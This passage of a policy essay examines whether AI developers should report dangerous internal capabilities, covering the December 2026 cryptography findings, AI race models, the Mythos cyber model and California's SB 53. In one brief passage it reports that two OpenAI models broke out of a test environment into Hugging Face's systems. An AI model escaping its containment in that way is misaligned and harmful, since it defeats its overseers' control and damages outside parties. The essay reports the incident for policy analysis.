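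Each new recipient of a report adds a place to attack. In one of Delaney and Acharya's own examples, a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. That is worse than leaking a description of the models.

Both sides are partly right, because the net effect on security depends on what the recipient does with the report. An agency that helps the developer strengthen its defences can lower the risk of theft by more than its own copy of the report raises it. To start, it needs only the kind of capability, roughly how advanced it is, and whom to call at the company. An agency that files the report and does nothing only adds to the risk. A developer can reasonably ask what help it will get in return, and a legislature should be able to answer. Delaney and Acharya's argument supports telling a body with real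 security expertise, but gives little support to publication or to sending copies to several agencies without that expertise.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In December 2026 two developers said that their unreleased models had found something dangerous, but did not disclose how. Banks, websites and bitcoin wallets rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, an older method, uses the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem and needs shorter keys. A large quantum computer could solve both, so NIST, the American standards agency, has issued "post-quantum" standards that use other mathematics. Organisations have been slow to adopt them. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that an executive order in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching.

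Anthropic had already published cryptographic weaknesses found by AI. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a new signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic could publish these openly because the attacks affected no system in use. It was more careful with its later papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new NIST standards. It showed them to a group of outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them as theoretical results with no practical consequences for current systems.

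The undisclosed findings concern cryptography that people use now. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the government, which warned the public on 2 December. Three days later the companies confirmed that the warning referred to their work. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies also moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

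### What outsiders worked out

The National Security Agency (NSA) had to tell operators what to replace, and its advice gave outsiders clues. On the day of the warning, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the advice with the agency's older recommendations. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) notes that the agency told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, but did not list RSA. Valsorda also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because AI companies had found it and nobody had mentioned progress in quantum hardware. He concluded that the common 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed.

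Another security specialist, Hurst (2026), read the same list with less confidence. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* points out that the agency had already recommended the larger curves and RSA, so they would have appeared in the advice with or without a new attack. This implies that a warning reveals less about a new discovery if it repeats advice the agency has given for years, though readers may also find it easier to ignore.

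More specific claims followed within days. On 3 December the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken in the cryptographers' sense, meaning weaker than they had believed. Two days later Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, relayed a rumour that a 256-bit key now gave about 85 bits of security instead of 128. Each bit doubles the work of an attack, so losing 43 bits would reduce that work by a factor of almost nine trillion. Cook still estimated that the energy for an attack would cost around $100 million, with a range of $10 million to $1 billion. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed any of this.

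If the rumours are right, outsiders identified the affected algorithms within hours and the severity within days, while the method stayed secret. If the rumours are wrong, the companies kept all three secret. Either way, the method was the easiest to protect because defenders did not need it. The names of the affected algorithms were much harder to protect, because defenders have to know what to replace and attackers read the same advice.

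An attacker who knows which algorithm is weak still has to find the weakness, but knows where to search. How much this helps is unclear. The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, but they made their discoveries separately, which suggests that other laboratories with strong models may make such discoveries too. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so each month of silence would also have left more messages exposed.

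### What the announcements set off

Some of the reaction was what the government wanted. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large companies endorsed the move to the new standards on the day of the warning. According to a timeline in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), Google's Chrome browser set 15 March 2027 as the date to stop trusting P-256 keys held by the authorities that vouch for websites.

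The official statements also caused confusion. The NSA called the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, a "significant threat". In a joint notice the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) found that people had read the NSA's text as meaning anything from the end of all cryptography to nothing at all.

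Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites, had received a briefing. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. His advice was broader than what Valsorda had inferred from the published text.

Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic curves. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported that bitcoin's price hit a two-year low the day after the warning. Four wallets that had been inactive for almost 17 years each moved 50 bitcoins to newer types of address, though their owners may have had reasons other than the warning. The companies' statement on 5 December calmed the market briefly. The price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

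Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blames the lack of detail for the worst speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. But complete silence was no longer possible by the time the government spoke. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague posts by employees and researchers who claimed to have seen findings, though some of the posts may have been about the lattice papers. On 30 November the same outlet reported that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography, and the report named the fields. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces other early rumours to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson,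 who had predicted that laboratories were holding back major results.

Much of the harm therefore came from not saying how severe the threat was. Ordinary people needed to know whether a thief could empty a small bitcoin wallet next week. One bitcoin researcher told people with less than $10 million that they didn't need to do anything yet, but he was not speaking for anyone who had announced the findings. An official estimate of the cost of an attack would have answered the question without revealing the method. Wealthy states could also have used it to judge whether they could afford an attack, so the agencies might have preferred to give a minimum figure rather than an exact one.

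People would also need a reason to believe the estimate. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer's blog *Cryptography Engineering*, explains that outsiders can easily check a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. A theoretical speed-up is harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof may need experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. Sharing either the code or the proof would reveal the method. A developer with a complete attack could instead keep the code private and recover keys chosen by an independent expert. For a speed-up that still takes too much computation to run in full, it is better to do what Anthropic did with its lattice papers and have a few outside cryptographers read the work in confidence, then tell the public how serious it is.

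The choice of reader also matters because the NSA both protects American secrets and breaks other countries' codes, so it can benefit from a weakness that others have not repaired. In this case it told people to move away from the weak algorithms, which is evidence of good faith. But a law that sent such findings only to an intelligence agency would rely on that agency to make the same choice each time. If an agency responsible for defence also received them, at least one reader would have no interest in leaving weaknesses unrepaired.

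Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but the public cannot check this because they have withheld the exact dates of discovery. A reporting duty could require a developer to give the recipient the date of discovery and the date of its first report. These dates could stay confidential and would not help anyone attack an algorithm.

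## Testing a claim that disclosure would make rivals speed up

News of a capability can prompt rivals to speed up in several ways. Suppose the developer whose internal model finds exploitable flaws in browsers announces this. Rivals learn that the goal is reachable and worth concentrating on. They may also learn which approach works, for example if the developer mentions that the ability came from general training in coding rather than a special security tool. And they learn who is ahead and by how much, which affects the risks they will take to catch up.

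A developer that announces a capability can leave out the method to hide which research direction it took, and leave out dates and scores to make its lead harder to judge. But the announcement will still show rivals that the capability is achievable.

An official who hears this objection should also ask whether speeding up would make the rival's work less safe. A rival could speed up after the announcement by hiring more engineers, which would not necessarily make anything more dangerous, or by cutting its safety testing from six weeks to two, which would. The formal models of AI races are about rivals that cut safety.

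### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

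Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a rival's success to a losing team depends on "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

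Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, every team knows every capability.

With no information, two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2 both choose complete safety. If one team cut its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by half a percentage point. But it would also add a 1% risk of disaster to the half of races it was going to win anyway, so it would gain nothing overall.

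With private information, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75 and so runs a 25% risk of disaster if it wins. Weaker teams take bigger risks because they seldom win, and so seldom face the consequences of their own carelessness.

When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses its safety level based on the size of its lead. Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. B considers A's success as bad as a disaster, so it loses nothing by dropping all its precautions, and doing so gives it a score of 1.2. A can then win only with a safety level of about 0.3 or less, which puts the risk of disaster at 70%. The risk would have been 25% if each team had known only its own capability. Now suppose B's capability is 0.3. A can be completely safe and still win, so public information reduces the risk from 25% to zero.

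In this example, public information raises the risk whenever the weaker team has more than half the capability of the stronger one, which happens half the time. The increases outweigh the reductions because the leader is already completely safe once the gap reaches 1, so widening it further makes no difference, while any narrowing below 1 adds risk.

Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster:

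| Enmity | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When µ is lower, cutting safety has more effect on who wins, so the risk rises. If enmity is also lower, public information becomes safer than private information. A developer can therefore cite this model to show that disclosure might raise the risk, but not that it generally does. Nor can a developer that knows its own capability use the model to claim the benefits of the no-information column.

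### Adding luck to the race

In that model the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its decisiveness parameter, m, measures how reliably a better score leads to victory. With two teams whose scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)). A team that leads by 0.3 wins 57% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 10.

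Public information has two opposite effects. Teams that find they are far apart compete less, and teams that find they are close cut their precautions. The second effect is larger only if the race is decisive and enmity is high. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once m passes about 6. At that level, a team with a lead of 0.3 wins about 86% of the time. In a less decisive race, cutting safety gains a team too little to be worth the danger.

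They also looked at races in which the loser's work, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Teams then take more risk under all three information conditions, because each benefits less from its own caution.

The laggard's capability also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology. In its model, a weak laggard does not deploy the technology unless it catches up with the leader. The same is true of a stronger laggard if the two states are only moderately hostile.

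*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Participants chose the unsafe option more often right after their opponent did. Those who were ahead tended to choose it less, and those who had fallen behind kept choosing it. This supports the idea that knowing their position affects how much risk people take. It also suggests that seeing a rival take precautions might make people more careful, which is a reason for developers to describe their safeguards when they disclose capabilities.

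### What the race models leave out

In these models, a team can use information to learn where it stands but not to become more capable. The models therefore cover news about who is ahead, but not news that a goal is reachable or that a research direction works. The second kind of news could matter more, because it helps a rival improve.

The effect depends on what the developer publishes. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mostly in computing power and data, so the race becomes closer. Suppose a leader needs six more months to make a finished system safe. It can take them if it is nine months ahead, but if published code has cut its lead to three months, it can't take them without letting a less careful rival overtake it. A statement of what a system can do closes the gap much less, and it gives governments and the public time to prepare. Publishing safety techniques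 is better still, provided they don't also make models more capable.

Some of the other assumptions fit today's developers badly. There is no single finishing line, and a company that comes second can still sell its model, so enmity between companies is presumably well below 1. Enmity is higher between the United States and China. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling China's ruling party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments. The objection is therefore stronger when the rival is a state rather than a company.

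The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster does not fit either, because a developer can cause harm without winning. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

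The objection has become stronger on one assumption, that the race is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat an expectation of fast progress as a sign that competitors think it is. Leading developers now say they may be close to automating AI research, and if they are right, a small lead could quickly become a large one. Developers who believe this may cut back on safety to gain a few weeks, even if they are wrong.

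### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. It also published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and when the model had more time to think. But it hid the model's full reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

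The Chinese developer DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, about four months after o1, it released R1 with its weights and a paper explaining the method. DeepSeek reported scores close to o1's.

The sequence shows that hiding the reasoning did not give OpenAI a long lead. OpenAI withheld the details of its method, but its charts showed rivals that the goal was reachable and roughly which approach worked. A developer that wants to keep rivals from following should worry about publishing such charts at least as much as about revealing its method.

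It is much harder to show that the news caused R1. DeepSeek had published a reinforcement-learning method for mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it was already working in this direction. Journalists had also been reporting on OpenAI's project since late 2023. Rivals could use and test o1 itself, and so learn far more than they would from a written report. OpenAI later said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. To judge how much the announcement mattered, one would need to know when DeepSeek moved staff and computing power onto reasoning models, and whether it did so because of o1. Even if the announcement did speed up DeepSeek's work, that would not show that the company had cut its safety testing.

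### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

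Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to a group of large technology companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems. For many unrepaired flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that lets a developer prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

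The announcement contained all three kinds of news. It showed that the goal was reachable, and the published test scores showed how far Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's next-best model. It also gave a hint about direction. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* notes that Anthropic said some of these abilities had emerged from general improvements rather than deliberate training. A rival could infer that it needed a better general model more than a secret technique.

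OpenAI responded within a week by offering vetted defenders a restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. But heise online's *After Anthropic Mythos* reports that OpenAI had launched the access programme in February, two months before the announcement. By early May, OpenAI was offering another restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who said this model was roughly on a par with Mythos. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos in 3 of 10. No earlier model had completed it.

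A month is very little time to plan, train and test a new frontier model, so OpenAI had probably done most of the work before it heard about Mythos. The announcement may have affected when OpenAI offered its models and to whom. The short gap is weak evidence that the news made OpenAI more capable, and better evidence that two leading developers already had similar capabilities.

### How governments and Chinese companies responded

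The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met Wall Street leaders on the day of the announcement to make sure they were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Ten days later, The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reported similar concern abroad and quoted the president of the European Central Bank describing Anthropic as a responsible company. Advocates of disclosure hope for responses like these.

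Governments also wanted the capability. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency was testing Mythos, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI was arranging access to its own model for the United States' closest intelligence partners.

Reactions in China fit the objection better. In a ChinaTalk translation, analysts at the consulting firm IDC complained that Chinese security companies could not use Mythos or see the flaws it had found, and would have to develop the technology themselves. The founder of the security company 360 said China must build its own equivalent, which he compared to a nuclear weapon, according to OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese officials feared an attack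 and were drafting sanctions in case Washington acted first.

Calls to build something do not show that it is being built faster. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and that a shortage of computing power holds them back. If so, news of a capability cannot by itself speed them up much, although it can lead them to move computing power from other projects. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a recent Claude model at working as an agent. That result shows how close the competition was, but gives little evidence of whether Mythos affected it.

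The Chinese complaints were also partly about exclusion. Anthropic had told everyone about the danger but given only some of them a way to fix their software. A company that can't get access to the model for defence has a reason to build one itself, so wider access for defenders might have weakened the signal to rivals to speed up. But it would also have given more people a chance to misuse or steal the model.

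In the United States, the government became more cautious about releases. Nolan reports that it suspended two later Anthropic models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures slowed sales and public access but did not stop either company from using its models internally to build the next ones.

### What voluntary announcements imply

Developers often publish the kind of information that they say would fuel a race. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Rivals could read that figure as a sign of progress towards automated AI research. Anthropic published it while calling for a way to coordinate a global pause, so it evidently thought the value of the warning outweighed the risk of spurring rivals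 on.

An official can compare this claim with what the developer has already chosen to disclose. A company that has published how much of its code AI writes can hardly claim that an updated figure in a report would start a race. If it announces capabilities to attract customers or investors, it should explain why disclosing the same information would be dangerous when a law requires it.

A developer's willingness to announce a capability does not prove that the announcement was harmless, because the developer gains the publicity while everyone bears the harm from a race. The developer also chooses when to announce and may wait until its lead is safe, whereas a legal deadline could force an announcement just as rivals are deciding what to work on. Companies also withhold some details from what they publish. Anthropic, for example, says that it redacts its published risk reports to remove information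 that could accelerate others. Voluntary announcements therefore weaken the objection to reporting similar facts at a similar time, but they are much weaker evidence about facts that no developer has ever published.

### Do rivals already know?

The leading developers hire each other's staff, test each other's products and read the same leaks. Before the April announcement, journalists had seen leaked Anthropic documents describing a new class of model larger than the company's existing ones. A rival that already expected such a model learned less from the announcement than the public did.

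This reply is strongest when the disclosure concerns whether a capability exists and the rivals are the few developers at the frontier. Rivals may know that a competitor is working on automated research without knowing that it has just succeeded, or that it has moved half its computing power onto the project. Smaller companies and some governments know even less. The effect of disclosure should be judged by comparing what a particular rival would learn from the report with its best current guess. Confirmation should change OpenAI's plans very little if it already puts the chance that Anthropic has a capability at 90%, but would be significant news if it puts the chance at 10%.

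### Do rivals guess worse than the truth?

When competitors keep their progress secret, they have to estimate how far along the others are, and they may estimate too high. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In 1957, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that when the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000.

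But Khrushchev had boasted publicly that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. A public claim that nobody can check may be worse than silence or the truth, because rivals have to allow for the possibility that it is true. If a developer's statement is meant to calm its competitors, someone they trust has to verify it.

The truth can also alarm rivals more than what they had guessed. The United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme until the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to the American programme, which launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without starting a regional arms race.

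Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, and each had other causes. Together they suggest that disclosure is more likely to calm a rival that overestimates the developer and to alarm one that underestimates how close the race is, so the developer needs to judge which mistake its rivals are making. Rivals may currently be overestimating developers in some areas, because employees hint at results that outsiders can't check, as they did before the cryptography announcement of December 2026.

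### Does a confidential report reach any rival?

A developer that objects to confidential reporting because it would make rivals speed up has to explain how a rival would get the report. If the developer fears a leak, its objection is about the recipient's security, and the official can test it as a security objection.

The recipient of a disclosure may also be a competitor. A government that learns that a domestic company has a powerful cyber capability may want to use it, as the NSA's tests of Mythos suggest. It may also press the company to stay ahead of China, or fund other companies to catch up. A legislature can reduce this danger by directing the report to an agency responsible for safety or defence and limiting what that agency may pass to those who buy or promote AI.

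Browser makers still need a warning eventually, so the race objection may justify a delay before publication but not permanent secrecy.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces one count in which about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, and nearly 10% at Anthropic.

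The letter confirms part of the race objection. Its signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. So people who work at these companies, and are in a good position to know, believe that rivals' progress affects how fast their own companies move.

But the remedy they asked for requires more information about internal models. Nolan reports that companies want a neutral body to verify that everyone is slowing down. That body would need to know what each developer is training and how it uses its models. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed, wanted to begin with more transparency at home about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress. He added that transparency alone would not solve an international race. A developer that supports a verified slowdown but opposes all reporting on internal models has to explain how the verification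 would work.

The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios. This suggests that news of a failure can make developers more cautious, even if news of a success may make them speed up. The evidence is thin, since OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and some of the preparation may have preceded the disclosure. Still, a rule requiring developers to disclose incidents should be easier to defend against the race objection than one requiring them to disclose achievements.

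### Antitrust law and talks between rivals

Developers could also try to calm a race by telling each other how far they have got. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, another signatory, warned that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust problems. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include a promise to delay better products. Exchanging sensitive plans can also be evidence of such an agreement, or be unlawful in itself if it harms competition.

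Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies had an agreement, not just that the executives held similar opinions. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government to act, which may help the companies insofar as they were calling for government action.

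Whatever happens to the suit, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage direct exchanges. The waiver might not come soon. In *AI & Antitrust*, published in November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A reporting duty avoids most of this problem, because each developer reports to comply with the law and does not have to agree on anything with its competitors. The recipient must still be careful about what it passes on. Telling OpenAI how much computing power Anthropic gives to automated research could prompt OpenAI to speed up, and might also help the two companies coordinate. Publishing an industry average is safer, although with so few developers, each could subtract its own figure and estimate the rest.

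### Questions for a developer that objects

Suppose the developer with the browser model accepts a confidential report but opposes publishing the sentence that says what the model can do. The official should ask which rival would react, and what that rival would learn beyond what it already suspects. Rivals learned much more from the same sentence in April 2026. Now, after Mythos, every serious competitor knows that AI can find and exploit flaws in browsers, so a second developer's announcement shows only that it has caught up.

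A developer that claims disclosure would make a rival speed up should say what the rival would do differently. A rival short of computing power may be unable to go faster, and one with plenty may already be working on the capability as fast as it can. The developer should also explain why the rival's reaction would reduce safety, for example because the rival has shortened its testing before when a competitor moved ahead. Internal messages about how the developer itself reacted to other companies' announcements would be useful evidence, and the developer is better placed than anyone to provide them.

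The official should also find out which part of the sentence would make rivals speed up. Browser makers need to know that the capability exists and roughly how soon others may have it, but not the model's exact scores, when it first succeeded or how much computing power it used. If the developer's evidence concerns only those details, the official can leave them out and publish the rest. If it concerns the capability's existence, a short delay may be reasonable while browser makers receive a private warning. The delay should have a fixed end date, because the developer will probably still have rivals when it expires.

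## Reporting in confidence to a state or European regulator

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to report in confidence on the risks of using their own models internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of these risks.

### How California came to choose confidentiality

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended "trust but verify", in which companies choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and officials check the disclosures. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced a new version of SB 53 the following month, based on that advice and on public disclosure.

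Amendments of 5 September 2025 removed risk assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure requirements. Developers would instead send confidential summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which normally deals with disasters. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They also dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and required some kinds of incident to be reported only if they cause actual harm.

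The same amendments that made the assessments confidential also removed the audits, though a legislature could have made one concession without the other. The combination is bad because, once the public could no longer read the assessments, someone else needed to check them.

### What the industry still objected to

Despite the change, three business groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter reprinted in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they called the quarterly schedule unnecessary and wanted "ironclad safeguards" to keep the summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries. Without these, they wrote, the requirements "could unintentionally make us less safe".

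The security worry is reasonable, given how often intruders have got into government files. But the version the groups were criticising already required Cal OES to restrict access, and it let a developer propose a different schedule. The groups also claim in their letter that the governor's experts had warned against this level of disclosure. In the passage they quote, however, the experts wrote that general details of risks can be public, and that details of specific vulnerabilities should go first to those who can fix them. This supports disclosing in stages, and a confidential summary of risks fits that approach well.

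Anthropic wrote in support of the law, arguing that without it, developers might face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This makes the race objection an argument for the law, because no large developer gains an advantage by staying silent if all of them have to report. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because it expected the law to formalise what it and other developers already did. But the practices it listed were published safety policies and reports on released models, so the confidential summaries would have been new work for Anthropic too.

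### Who reports, and on what

The duty falls on "large frontier developers". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company can therefore be covered without ever releasing a model. But a small company with a very capable internal model files no summaries. The business groups pointed out this gap, citing China's DeepSeek as an example of what small developers can do.

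The developer must send "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

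This report covers risk, and it can leave out most of what the model can do. For the internal model that finds exploitable flaws in browsers, the summary should cover the danger that the model attacks someone without supervision. It does not have to mention that browser makers have flaws to repair, or that other developers may soon sell a similar model. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 probably fall outside the definition if staff supervised the models that found them. A developer could comply with SB 53 and never tell California about an unreleased capability that the public needs to prepare for.

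The phrase "any assessment" is also a problem, because a developer that has assessed nothing has nothing to summarise. SB 53 addresses this indirectly by requiring the developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses the risks of internal use, and to follow that framework. But the developer writes the framework, so it largely decides how much there will be to report.

The law also does not specify a format. A summary does not have to include test scores, a description of the tests or a comparison with the developer's public models. It must not contain a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. A cautious company lawyer will probably consider a short summary safer than a detailed one.

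### The schedule

Summaries are due every three months, "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. Cal OES does not have to approve the schedule. If a developer chose to send one summary a year, the state would have to argue that this was unreasonable, and the law gives no guidance on what counts as reasonable.

Three months is already a long interval compared with the pace of development. A developer could begin using a model the day after it files and release it before the next summary is due. The law mentions written updates "as appropriate" but does not specify what should prompt one.

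### What happens to a summary

Developers file reports through an online portal that members of the public also use to report incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which belongs to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, describes the portal. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to protect reports on internal use from unauthorised access and to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 sets no date for deleting these reports.

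SB 53 also does not expressly tell anyone to analyse the summaries, although the office "shall review" the incident reports that developers submit. In its cost estimate, the legislature likewise expected the office to "receive" summaries and "review" incident reports, at a total cost that might reach the low millions of dollars a year. Officials may well read every summary closely, but SB 53 would allow them to file the summaries unread.

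The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, with no end date. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such an exemption, and they wrote that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. They did not mention trade secrets. A developer would still have a good argument that the state had promised it secrecy, so if a later legislature decided to publish old summaries, the state might have to pay for any trade secrets in them, as in the Monsanto case.

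Other parts of government have no clear right to see the internal-use summaries. SB 53 lets Cal OES and the attorney general pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Kwon and Casper read this as a general power to share reports, but the clause does not list the summaries. This omission protects developers from having their summaries passed from agency to agency. But if a summary described a danger to browsers, Cal OES would have no express power to send it to a federal agency that could help.

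Only the attorney general can sue over a missing or misleading summary. For the smallest company that has to file, the maximum penalty for a violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

### The first year

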